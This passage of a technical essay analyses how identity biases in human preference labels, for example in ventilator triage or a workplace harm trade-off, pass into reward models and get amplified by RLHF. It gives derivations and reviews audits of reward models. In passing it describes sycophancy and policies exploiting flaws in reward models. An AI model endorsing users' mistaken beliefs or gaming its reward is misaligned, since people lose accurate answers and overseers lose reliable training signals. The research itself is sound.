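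A labeller may also use age only as a clue to survival. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) notes that age strongly predicts how Covid patients fare, but that ethicists disagree about using it in triage. A labeller who assumes that an 80-year-old is less likely to recover is making a factual estimate. The child case gives both patients the same chance of recovery, so a labeller who still favours the child needs a different justification.

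An impartial judge should take vulnerability into account, because the same injury can do more damage to a frail person. But people's beliefs about who is vulnerable are often wrong. In *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, Hester and Gray cite research in which both White and Black nurses believed that Black patients feel less pain than White patients. A label based on that belief rests on a factual error, even if it was meant to account for vulnerability. Information about the individual patient is a better basis for judging vulnerability than group membership.

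The German commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but prohibited distinctions by age or physical constitution once a crash is unavoidable. A car could slow down near a playground, for example, but could not be programmed to hit an adult instead of a child. The combination makes sense because slowing down delays the adult by a few seconds, while hitting the adult could be fatal.

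In the pregnancy case, a labeller may be counting two lives instead of one. Reasonable people persistently disagree about whether a fetus counts as a second life, and from what stage. A developer takes a side in that dispute either by marking the preference as an error or by training on it as if it were a fact.

According to the argument from past injustice, ignoring identity can preserve an unfair starting point. Wang and colleagues use this argument against "color-blind" standards of fairness, which they think ignore historical discrimination and make present inequalities look natural. If earlier researchers had repeatedly subjected one group to dangerous trials, there would be a case for asking others to bear the next risk. Liberals' reluctance to sacrifice Tyrone Payton might have a similar justification.

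But the person who bears the new harm need not have caused or gained from the old one, and the person spared need not have suffered from it. The argument for redress is stronger for allocating jobs or research risks than for choosing who dies, because nobody can compensate the person who dies. American law allows remedies for past discrimination as exceptions that courts can examine, whereas an identity effect in preference labels has no stated reason or limit. Uhlmann and colleagues' participants also denied that race should matter, so a developer could not present their answers as a considered judgement in favour of redress. The developer might still defend the answers as right for reasons the participants did not hold.

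### Identity as noise or signal

Hester and Gray distinguish two ways for psychologists to handle identity. Researchers who treat it as noise vary or measure characteristics such as race and gender, then control for them statistically to see whether a result holds across people. Researchers who treat it as signal build identity into their theory and vary only the characteristics they expect to change the judgement. Hester and Gray prefer the signal approach, partly because averaging over every identity may combine acts that people see as quite different.

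They also object to the number of participants required. Their example is an experiment with three conditions that varies the race and gender of both judge and target, plus the judge's religion and politics. They say it would need 3,200 participants at 50 per cell. That figure leaves out the three conditions. Including them gives 192 cells and 9,600 participants, which strengthens their objection.

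This advice is about explaining judgements, not about which judgements are right. Someone can treat identity as signal to understand a prejudice, then decide to remove that prejudice. But developers who treat identity as noise in preference labels and average it away are making the moral assumption that identity should not affect the answer. That assumption is easy to defend for gender in the workplace case and much harder for age in the child case.

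Wang and colleagues found the same assumption in tests of language models. Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded identical treatment of groups. Their alternative includes eight areas, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer treats groups differently and 1,000 where it treats them alike. In one question, a shop has a no-hats rule, and the model must pick which item the shop might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so an answer that ignores religion gets the law wrong. By the same reasoning, an identity effect of zero in preference labels can also be an error.

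*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models that fail such questions may be able to identify the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. Asking models which differences matter before asking for a decision improved results for ten models on four benchmarks. People may take the same shortcut, which could explain some of the votes for equal treatment when Bigman and Gray asked whether a car should save more people or fewer.

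## How an identity effect passes from labels into a reward model

Reward model training includes no check on whether an identity effect in the labels is justified. A modest effect in the labels can become nearly a fixed rule in the trained policy, or it can disappear. The outcome depends largely on where the identity attribute appears and how strongly developers optimise the policy.

### Identity in the response or in the prompt

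In the ventilator case, one draft gives the machine to the man and the other gives it to the woman, so every label is a choice between identities. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) models a labeller's score for a response as the response's true quality plus a personal bonus if it has a certain attribute, such as a woman's name. If the two drafts are equally good and only one has the attribute, only the bonus affects the pick. If both have it, the bonus cancels. This path from identity to label is called the response route here, because identity differs between the two responses.

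In the workplace case, the prompt fixes who suffers, so both drafts concern men or both concern women, and they differ in whether they accept the harm. A reward bonus for drafts about men would cancel out in every comparison, but the labels can still contain an identity effect that enters through the prompt. That effect is visible only when the labels for one prompt are compared with the labels for the other.

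The invented example from earlier shows how. With men suffering, 62 per cent of labellers picked the draft that recommends the programme, and with women suffering, 48 per cent did. These shares correspond to score gaps of 0.49 and −0.08 between the recommending draft $R$ and the cautioning draft $C$. The identity effect in the scores is the difference between the two gaps:

$$[r(\text{men}, R) - r(\text{men}, C)] - [r(\text{women}, R) - r(\text{women}, C)] = 0.49 - (-0.08) = 0.57$$

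Statisticians call this an interaction. The reward for accepting the harm depends on who bears it.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a reward model that scored identical responses about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, and about the same amount higher for a man than for a woman. This constant shift is not an interaction, and it does no harm in a training method that compares responses only with other responses to the same prompt, because it raises all of them equally. The same reward model also favoured responses tailored to the demographic group in the prompt, which did matter because it changed which response scored highest within a prompt.

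Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to endorse whatever the user already believes, offers a close parallel. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that labellers can favour agreement for users on both sides of a dispute. The labels then favour neither side overall, but they do favour responses that match the view in the prompt. Labels on the workplace case could likewise be balanced overall between recommending and cautioning.

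A reward model can learn a response-route effect by representing only who gets the ventilator, but to learn a prompt-route effect it must combine the identity in the prompt with the advice in the draft. A very simple model that adds one number for the identity and another for the advice can't do this. The identity number cancels when two drafts for the same prompt are compared, so the model can learn only one gap between the drafts' scores for both versions of the prompt. With equal numbers of labels for each version, it would predict 55 per cent for both, halfway between 62 and 48, and the identity effect would disappear. A neural network that processes the prompt and the draft together can represent the interaction, so a more capable reward model can reproduce a bias that a simpler one would average away.

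### Why the score gap equals the log-odds

The earlier examples converted label shares into score gaps without showing why the conversion works. Let $p$ be the share of labellers who pick the first draft and $g$ the first draft's score minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, write the expected penalty in reward-model training as

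$$L(g) = -p \ln \sigma(g) - (1 - p) \ln(1 - \sigma(g))$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(g) - p$. The penalty therefore falls as $g$ rises for as long as the predicted share is below the real one, and it starts to climb once the prediction is too high. It is smallest where the two match:

$$\sigma(g) = p \quad \Longrightarrow \quad g = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that the first draft wins, so the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, 87.7 per cent of participants saved the women, which gives odds of about 7.1 to 1 and the gap of 1.96 given earlier.

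This result assumes that the reward model can fit each pair exactly and that $p$ is known. But Lin and colleagues note that a pair in an open dataset usually appears only once, with one label. They calculate that estimating a share between 30 and 70 per cent to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the confidence required, which is far too expensive. If a model memorised single labels, every share it fitted would be 0 or 100 per cent, and the gaps would grow towards infinity. Reward models avoid this when they use the same parameters for many pairs, because the effective $p$ is then the share across all the cases that the model treats as similar. A bias that appears across thousands of loosely related trade-offs can therefore reach the reward model even if no case has a second label.

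The derivation also shows that training can't separate labeller bias from a real difference in quality. Suppose a draft that favours the woman wins 61 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.44. The labellers might favour women by that amount and the drafts might be equally good, or the labellers might be impartial and the draft might be better. Both explanations predict the same labels. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that labels from a connected pool of labellers determine how much more biased one labeller is than another, but not how biased the whole pool is. They call the choice of a zero point normative, so a developer needs an outside standard to decide how much of the gap is bias.

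### From ratings to label shares

The experiments on instrumental harm mostly collected ratings, and it takes some assumptions to estimate what those ratings would imply for preference labels. In the workplace experiment, acceptance was 0.39 standard deviations higher when men suffered. Imagine that a choice between the two versions simply compares two independent ratings, one for each version, and that the ratings follow bell curves of equal width. The probability that the version with men suffering gets the higher rating is

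$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.39}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.276) \approx 0.61$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for the difference between two independent ratings varying more than either rating alone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same formula for comparisons between uncertain values. A share of 61 per cent gives a score gap of 0.44.

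The 61 per cent figure is rough. The experiment was small, and its data are compatible with a true share from about 52 to 69 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the labellers resemble the experiment's paid American participants, see no difference in quality between the drafts, and cannot rate them as equally acceptable.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two ratings are independent. Someone who judges both versions will usually give them similar ratings, because a person who dislikes such programmes dislikes both. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.9, the personal attitude mostly cancels out, and the same difference of 0.39 produces a share of 81 per cent. This may help explain why forced choices such as Bigman and Gray's can be so lopsided when separate ratings differ so little. But people who see both versions may also notice the swap and correct themselves, which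 would make their choices less lopsided.

The calculation so far covers the response route, in which labellers choose between victims. For the prompt route, suppose a labeller picks the recommending draft whenever they would rate the programme above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The experiment's averages of 4.51 and 3.94 then imply that 64 per cent would pick it when men suffer and 48 per cent when women do. The resulting interaction in the scores is about 0.63. The same experiment can therefore lead to a score difference of 0.44 or 0.63, depending on how developers turn the trade-off into a labelling task.

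### Amplification in policy training

A score gap has no effect on users until developers train a policy on the reward model's scores. During training, a penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, multiplied by a number $b$ that sets the penalty's strength.

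Consider a prompt with only two possible drafts. The policy starts by giving the first draft with probability $q$ and ends by giving it with probability $t$. Training looks for the $t$ that makes the following as large as possible:

$$t\,g - b\left[t \ln\frac{t}{q} + (1 - t)\ln\frac{1 - t}{1 - q}\right]$$

Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{q}{1 - q} \times e^{g/b}$$

The trained odds are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{g/b}$. If the policy started from even odds and the reward model fitted the labels exactly, the trained odds equal the odds among labellers raised to the power $1/b$. At $b = 1$ the policy reproduces the labellers' split, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed. At $b = 0.1$ the power is ten, so odds of 61 to 39, or about 1.55 to 1, become about 80 to 1, a probability of 99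 per cent.

The table applies the formula to three label shares, starting from even odds. Xiao and colleagues used the table's three penalty strengths in their experiments, and Ferrara and colleagues used 0.1 throughout.

| Share of labels for the favoured side | Score gap | Policy at $b = 1$ | Policy at $b = 0.5$ | Policy at $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (Moral Machine, gender) | 0.24 | 56% | 62% | 92% |
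| 61% (workplace ratings, converted) | 0.44 | 61% | 71% | 99% |
| 87.7% (Bigman and Gray, forced choice) | 1.96 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Without a penalty, a policy always gives the preferred response, however small its lead. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51 of 100 labellers prefer one response, and the preferences of the other 49 have no effect on which response the policy gives.

Even a very small tilt in the labels can matter. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the label share shifts from 50 to 53 per cent, which moves the score gap by 0.12. At $b = 0.1$, this triples the odds and raises the policy's share from 50 to 77 per cent.

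Direct preference optimisation also changes the policy's log-odds by $g/b$, but without a reward model. This is because it fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels using $b$ times the change in log-odds as the score gap.

On the prompt route, the formula applies to each version of the prompt separately. If labellers recommended the programme 62 per cent of the time when men suffer and 48 per cent when women do, then at $b = 0.1$ the policy would recommend it 99 per cent of the time for men and 31 per cent for women. The gap would grow from 14 percentage points to 68 because the labellers' two shares lie on opposite sides of 50 per cent. If the shares were instead 70 and 60 per cent, the policy would recommend the programme more than 98 per cent of the time in both versions, so the gap in behaviour would nearly vanish. The reward model would still score the two versions differently, however,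 and the gap in behaviour could reappear on a less popular programme.

### When the tilt does not grow

The formula describes an endpoint that real training may never reach. When Ferrara and colleagues planted a tilt of 0.95 in artificial labels, the trained model moved from even odds to 96 per cent, while the formula predicts more than 99.9 per cent. Developers often stop training early to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues argue that this reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the training objective still has the same endpoint.

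The effect of $b$ also depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty, so $b = 0.1$ amplifies strongly only if the scores keep the scale that the Bradley-Terry fit gave them. Developers who shrink the scores before policy training weaken the amplification. If $b$ is above 1 on the original scale, the tilt shrinks. At $b = 2$, for example, a 61 per cent share becomes about 55 per cent in the policy.

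The policy's starting probability matters just as much. Multiplying the odds by 80 raises a policy's chance of favouring the woman from 50 to 99 per cent, but a policy that starts at 0.01 per cent ends at less than 1 per cent. A policy that starts at exactly 0 or 100 per cent doesn't move at all. Xiao and colleagues found that for pairs of whole responses the starting probabilities of Llama-2-7B, an open language model, were very often close to these extremes, perhaps because length alone makes a text less probable. But the policy may still be close to undecided at the word where it names the man or the woman, so the extreme probabilities offer less protection against an identity effect than they seem to.

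The policy can also put most of its probability on a third kind of response. Suppose that some drafts propose a coin toss instead of choosing by gender, and that labellers like these drafts enough that they score two points higher than drafts that choose the man or the woman. At $b = 0.1$ the policy would propose a coin toss almost every time. The odds between the man and the woman would still be tilted, but few users would see the tilt. Many people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it, so this could well happen in the ventilator case if labellers compare drafts of this kind.

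Real responses also differ in many ways besides identity. Shapira and colleagues worked out that, when optimisation is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if the responses that show it have a higher average score than the ones that don't. Only comparisons between a response with the behaviour and one without it can create that difference, which depends on the average log-odds of labellers' choices rather than the average share. Suppose labellers pick the draft that favours the woman 60 per cent of the time on nine pairs in ten, but only 1 per cent of the time on the tenth, where that draft is badly written. They pick it 54 per cent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so drafts that favour the man would get the higher average score. When optimisation is strong, the average matters less and the few highest-scoring responses matter more, which can reverse the direction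 again.

A reward model that fits its labels poorly can also lose the tilt. Shapira and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much of it survives. If every probability lies between 10 and 90 per cent, the limit is the average tilt minus 1/0.09 (about 11) times the model's average error. A tilt of 0.44 is therefore sure to survive average errors of up to about 4 percentage points, and may survive larger ones.

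Some developers use the scores to choose among responses rather than to train the policy. In this method, known as best-of-$N$, the policy writes several responses and the user sees the one that scores highest. If the responses differ only in whom they favour, and the policy is equally likely to favour either side, the size of the score gap between the sides does not affect the choice. With eight responses, the chance that all eight favour the lower-scoring side is 1 in 256, so users would see a response favouring the higher-scoring side 99.6 per cent of the time, whether its lead was 0.01 or 2. In practice the responses would also vary in quality, and that variation would outweigh a very small lead.

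Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test the link between reward gaps and behaviour. They wrote a user's mistaken belief into factual questions, generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. As $N$ grew, best-of-$N$ selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. This supports the claim that the sign of the reward gap predicts whether selection increases or reduces a behaviour, but it doesn't show that identity effects are as common as sycophantic ones.

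### Labellers who lean in opposite directions

So far $p$ has stood for a single pool of labellers. Suppose that 60 per cent of them choose the draft that favours the woman 70 per cent of the time, and the other 40 per cent choose it 30 per cent of the time. The overall share is

$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$$

The corresponding score gap is only 0.16, which a group of nearly impartial people could also produce, even though nobody in this pool is impartial. Each group on its own would have produced a gap of 0.85, in opposite directions.

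The small pooled gap can still be amplified. At $b = 0.1$, a 54 per cent preference for the woman's draft becomes 83 per cent. The smaller group gets this system too, although it would have picked the man's draft 70 per cent of the time.

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response but not the labeller's identity, so it cannot learn each group's tilt separately. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a policy with no information about who labelled what can reflect only the bias that labellers share, not the differences between them. In their artificial data, one of three groups leaned the opposite way from the other two on names associated with Black Americans. The average labeller had a bias of 1.13, but the pooled votes showed a tilt of only 0.70. The victim's identity, by contrast, is in the text, so the reward model can make its scores depend on it.

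The mix of labellers can also be an accident of recruitment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions provide about as much information as 48 independent ones if labels within a group have a correlation of just 0.1. Nobody has measured the real correlation among labellers, so the figure is only an illustration. But a developer who hires through a few agencies in a few places could get a pool that leans one way by chance.

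### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

This follows from extending the log-odds result. With two drafts, the best fit makes the predicted share equal the real one. With three or more, a single score per draft often can't match every pairwise share, and the best fit instead makes each draft's total predicted wins equal its total real wins. A draft with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the draft with the most real wins must have the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a model that can give any draft any score, and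 developers who compare every pair of drafts equally often.

Borda count and majority vote are the same with only two drafts, but they can disagree with three. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a small example with five people and three colours. The same pattern of votes can arise in the ventilator case. Three labellers might prefer a coin toss to saving the woman, and saving the woman to saving the man. Two others might dislike leaving the matter to chance and rank the woman first, the man second and the coin toss last.

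| Draft | Wins against the coin toss | Wins against the woman | Wins against the man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the woman | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Toss a coin | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Save the man | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Three out of five labellers prefer the coin toss to either alternative, but the Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes scores the draft that saves the woman about 0.31 above the coin toss, because that draft wins every comparison with the draft that saves the man. At $b = 0.1$, a policy that started with equal probabilities for the three drafts would save the woman about 95 per cent of the time. If the developers had left out the draft that saves the man, the coin toss would have scored highest. So labels from a pool in which most people prefer impartial treatment can produce a policy that nearly always favours one sex, and whether this happens can depend on which drafts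 are compared.

This doesn't always happen. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that RLHF settles on the response that beats every other in pairwise votes if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, and that it may fail to if the model doesn't fit. The votes above don't fit Bradley-Terry, because the labellers belong to two camps with different orderings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result, from 2025, that RLHF respects majorities if a single person labels each pair. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the Borda result may describe large pools with repeated labels better than it describes some of the data in use.

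Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications and learns from its users' preferences. Most users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the few students who need them and slightly benefits everyone else. In a trade-off decision, labellers from the group that bears the harm may be outvoted in the same way. Collecting graded answers rarely helps because, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

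Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average benefit from comparisons alone. Comparisons do give the correct ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. An identity effect that is stronger in some labellers than in others probably doesn't meet this condition, because it shifts only some responses.

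### Cases that nobody labelled

Developers label only a tiny fraction of the situations an AI system will face. A reward model can generalise to the rest because it is usually a language model that already associates words before it sees any labels. Training on the labels strengthens whichever internal features predict the labellers' picks. If labellers tend to pick drafts that favour women, a feature that responds to the word "woman" can gain weight, and the same feature may also respond to the name Emily or the word "nurse".

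A toy calculation shows how far an identity effect can spread. Suppose a reward model has a single feature for how strongly a text suggests that a patient is a woman, and it has learned from the labels a gap of 0.44 between a patient described as a woman and one described as a man. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that the difference in this feature between Emily and Greg is 80 per cent of the difference between "woman" and "man", and the difference between a nurse and a builder is 50 per cent of it.

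| Patients in the prompt | Score gap | Policy at $b = 0.1$, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man (labelled) | 0.44 | 99% for the woman |
| Emily and Greg (unlabelled) | 0.35 | 97% for Emily |
| A nurse and a builder (unlabelled) | 0.22 | 90% for the nurse |

No labeller expressed a view about nurses and builders. A male nurse would gain from the tilt toward nurses and a female builder would lose, which is hard to defend even for someone who thinks women should have priority. Checking the policy only on prompts that mention gender would not reveal the tilt.

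The labels do not determine how far an identity effect spreads. If every labelled case concerns ventilators, the labels fit a reward model that favours women only for ventilators, one that favours women in all medical decisions, and one that favours whoever the text portrays as more vulnerable. All three would incur the same training penalty on the labelled cases but behave differently on a kidney transplant or a mine rescue. Which one results depends on the model's earlier training and architecture, neither of which developers control very precisely. Bias did spread across subjects in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), where gender bias that researchers added to labels about job recommendations also changed the trained models' film recommendations.

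The prompt route should spread less easily, since the model has to detect both that an identity is present and that a draft accepts harm to the person with that identity. A reward model could learn this combination for staff programmes and fail to apply it to painkillers. But the features involved are general, and a large model that represents "accepts harm to men" as a single concept could apply it to any prompt in which men are harmed, including prompts that identify them only as miners or soldiers.

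## What has been found in trained reward models and language models

Calculations can predict that bias in preference labels will reach a trained policy, but confirming it takes an experiment. The most direct experiment is in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), where biased labels about jobs also changed film recommendations. The researchers added the bias themselves, so they knew its size and source.

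### Bias added on purpose

A language model read descriptions of people and recommended one of two jobs for each, one in which women hold at least 90 per cent of the posts and one in which they hold at most 10 per cent. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's. The researchers counted how often the recommendation fitted the stereotype. A model that ignores the name and pronouns recommends the same job both times, which fits the stereotype once, so it scores exactly 50 per cent.

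The researchers used language models instead of human labellers. Each model ranked the two possible recommendations by the standards of the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, and 52 to 58 per cent of the top choices fitted the stereotype. The researchers then flipped the choices that did not fit, each with a probability that they raised in steps from 0 to 1. If 55 per cent of the labels fit at the start, flipping a fifth of the rest raises the share to 64 per cent, and flipping four-fifths raises it to 91 per cent. The share at the lowest non-zero probability is therefore close to the 61 per cent estimated earlier from ratings of the workplace programme.

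The researchers fine-tuned five existing reward models on 400 of these labels. Each reward model then picked the higher-scoring recommendation for 2,000 new prompts, and the researchers trained three open language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) to imitate the picks. The more labels the researchers had flipped, the more often the language models recommended stereotyped jobs in new cases. The researchers call the increase substantial, but the paper plots the results as curves and does not include a table of them.

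The film test used public ratings to pair films that women like more than men do with films that men like more than women do. The models were asked which of the two to suggest to a friend with a woman's or a man's name. Those trained on biased job labels matched the film to the friend's gender more often. This tendency came from labels that had nothing to do with films, although it is reasonable to guess that a woman will like a film that women rate highly. It spread to films while the language models were learning to imitate job recommendations. It can't have spread inside the reward models, because none of them scored an answer about films. A developer who checks only the reward model would miss this spread.

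The effect of flipping a given share of labels depends on what the reward model can detect about the person. Suppose the original labels favour whichever job suits the description, and that this job sometimes goes against the stereotype. If a fifth of the labels in those cases flip, four-fifths still favour the suitable job. A reward model that can detect suitability will keep choosing that job, so the bias stays hidden until more than half of the labels flip. For a reward model that can detect only names and jobs, the labels split 64 to 36 in favour of the stereotype. Because the researchers kept only the higher-scoring answer, this model would choose the stereotyped job every time. The same would hold for labels on trade-offs, where labellers respond to the size of the benefit as well as to who suffers.

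Recommending a job to somebody does not harm them for the good of others, so the experiment does not test instrumental harm. Random flips are also more uniform than human bias, which varies between labellers and between cases. The researchers ran each setting once, and they trained the models by imitation, not reinforcement learning. But only the labels changed from one dose to the next, so the experiment shows, as no other study in this section can, that biased labels caused biased behaviour.

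### Why a rubric can block the path

The researchers also trained models on a reward built from a rubric, and these models changed little as the bias grew. A rubric is a list of specific things to look for in an answer, each with its own scale. This one has 329 items, which Claude Opus 4.7 derived from the constitution, and the experiments used 89 of them. A language model grades each answer on every item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades:

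$$r = \beta_1\phi_1 + \beta_2\phi_2 + \dots + \beta_{89}\phi_{89}$$

Each $\phi$ is the answer's grade on one item and each $\beta$ is that item's weight. The labels determine only the weights, so a bias in the labels can enter the reward only if some combination of items can express it.

One item covers unequal treatment. The grader removes the name and other signs of identity from the prompt, gets a new answer from the same model, and rates from 0 to 4 how much the original answer differs from the new one. The rating measures only the size of the difference, so it can't show which gender the model favoured.

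Suppose the jobs are dental hygienist and roofer, and the answer to the nameless version of the prompt is "roofer". "Roofer" scores 0 and "hygienist" scores 3, whether the person is Ashley or Michael. If the item has a negative weight, the reward favours roofing for both of them. If biased labels somehow made the weight positive, it would favour the hygienist's job for both. Either way, the recommendation fits the stereotype for one person out of two, and the score stays at 50 per cent. The reward can't learn the stereotype from this item, because it would have to favour different jobs for Ashley and Michael.

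Other items might let bias through. If the grader has the same stereotype, it could rate recommending the hygienist's job as showing more care for the person's situation when that person is Ashley. The researchers acknowledge that bias can leak through any item that happens to correlate with stereotyped recommendations.

Their comparison also slightly favours the rubric. They set its weights using 200 hiring labels and 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects, while the ordinary reward models learned only from 400 hiring labels. Some of the rubric's stability may therefore come from having a smaller share of biased labels in its data. Its structure is still the more likely explanation, because the results changed little even when they flipped every contrary hiring label.

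Another advantage of rubric weights is that people can read them. When the researchers fitted the rubric to Gemma's rankings, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. They could see the mistake and replace the weight with a penalty. In an ordinary reward model, the mistake would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

In a trade-off decision, a rubric's protection against identity effects would depend on the grader. The item "takes the harm to the minority seriously" does not mention gender, but a grader that treats harm to women as graver would still score the two versions of the workplace case differently. A rubric can also block an identity effect that people are prepared to defend. For example, labels could not teach a rubric-based reward model to favor a child over an 80-year-old unless one of the rubric's items reflected age.

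### Reward models trained on human preferences

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) looked for identity effects in reward models trained on unaltered human preference data. One of their sources pairs Reddit comments and infers from upvotes which comment people preferred. Another is a public set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

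Researchers trained a reward model, then put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of an answer and checked whether the score changed. They report one case in detail, a reward model they built from the language model Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal advice forum. It scored the same answer higher with "I am a woman." than with "I am a man." about 90 per cent of the time, and higher with "I am black." than with "I am white." about 79 per cent of the time.

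These percentages are a poor measure of the effect's strength, because a tiny advantage can decide every comparison between identical answers, as it could with the two bystanders on the footbridge. Kumar and colleagues got a better measure from pairs of different answers, one of which had won on upvotes, by adding the woman's sentence to one answer and the man's to the other. Without the added sentences, the reward model picked the winner 79 per cent of the time. It did so about 85 per cent of the time with the woman's sentence on the winner and the man's on the loser, and about 70 per cent with the sentences swapped. Swapping the sentences therefore changed the model's choice for at least 15 pairs in 100, but the content of the answers still mattered more.

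The introductory sentence describes the person giving the advice, and nobody in these cases is harmed to benefit others. The researchers also note that people seldom introduce themselves this way. Almost any self-description helped, since even "I am a man." beat no introduction 93 per cent of the time. The reward model may have learned that personal comments do well on Reddit, with gender and race having an additional effect.

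The researchers found effects of similar size with seven different starting models, and they take this as evidence that the bias comes from the preference data. This would be more convincing if their summary showed the direction of the effect. The summary averages only the size, so it would look the same even if some of the seven models favoured women and others favoured men.

### Audits of released reward models

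Several teams have audited published reward models for bias. The audits cover matters such as how the models treat a particular dialect, whose preferences they match and whether they reward stereotypes. They do not test how the models score decisions about who should bear a harm.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports tests of 17 reward models on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. The researchers took RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and converted its text into African American Language with software that applies fixed grammar and spelling rules. The reward models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often after the conversion, and the drop was statistically reliable for 12 of the 17. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward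 model scored the refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that gave out a PIN higher after the conversion.

All 17 reward models also gave the mainstream versions higher scores on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On pairs of texts that people had written, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no reliable difference. The conversion software may produce awkward sentences that would score badly in any dialect. But the human texts were mostly social media posts, which the researchers had to score without a prompt, and reward models are rarely given such input. The audit shows that reward models handle the converted text worse, but not that they penalise the dialect as people write it.

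Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, asked whose preferences nine reward models reproduce. They used PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings mentioned earlier, whose participants also reported their age, gender, religion and other characteristics. For each group, they calculated how often a reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the group's members. They then calculated the difference between the rates for the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

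The gap in how often a reward model agreed with labellers of different genders was between 1 and 6 percentage points, and for five of the nine models it could be due to chance. For religion, the gaps ran from 8 to 16 points. These gaps look large partly because they compare the highest and lowest of about ten groups, and small groups often have extreme averages by chance. One model's 10-point gap between religions was well within what chance could produce. A reward model could also agree with men and women equally often but score harm to them differently, which these figures would not show.

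Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and then scored the answers. Compared with answers written as a man, those written as a woman scored 0.10 higher and those written as a non-binary person scored 0.45 lower. Answers written as a non-religious person scored higher than those written as a follower of any religion. But GPT-4o wrote all the answers, so the gaps may reflect how well it imitated each group.

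The researchers also tried to remove the gaps by training two reward models to give such answers equal scores. In one of them, the average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 85 to 74 per cent, a large loss for a fairly small gain.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found a similar problem with opinions on controversial topics. Reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and could consistently reward harmful stereotypes. Using prompts to steer the models towards a group's views did not solve the problem.

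Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) show in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* that a single bias score can hide differences between subjects. They tested 27 models and examined five closely. One of their tests uses short texts with two possible continuations, one that follows a stereotype and one that reverses it. The reward model Skywork-8B scored the stereotyped continuation higher 51 per cent of the time, which looks almost neutral. The table separates this result by subject, with figures converted from the log-odds they report.

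| Subject of the stereotype | How often Skywork-8B scored the stereotyped continuation higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |

Opposite tendencies had cancelled out. Of the study's 16 purpose-built reward models, 12 reliably favoured gender stereotypes and none reliably favoured the reverse.

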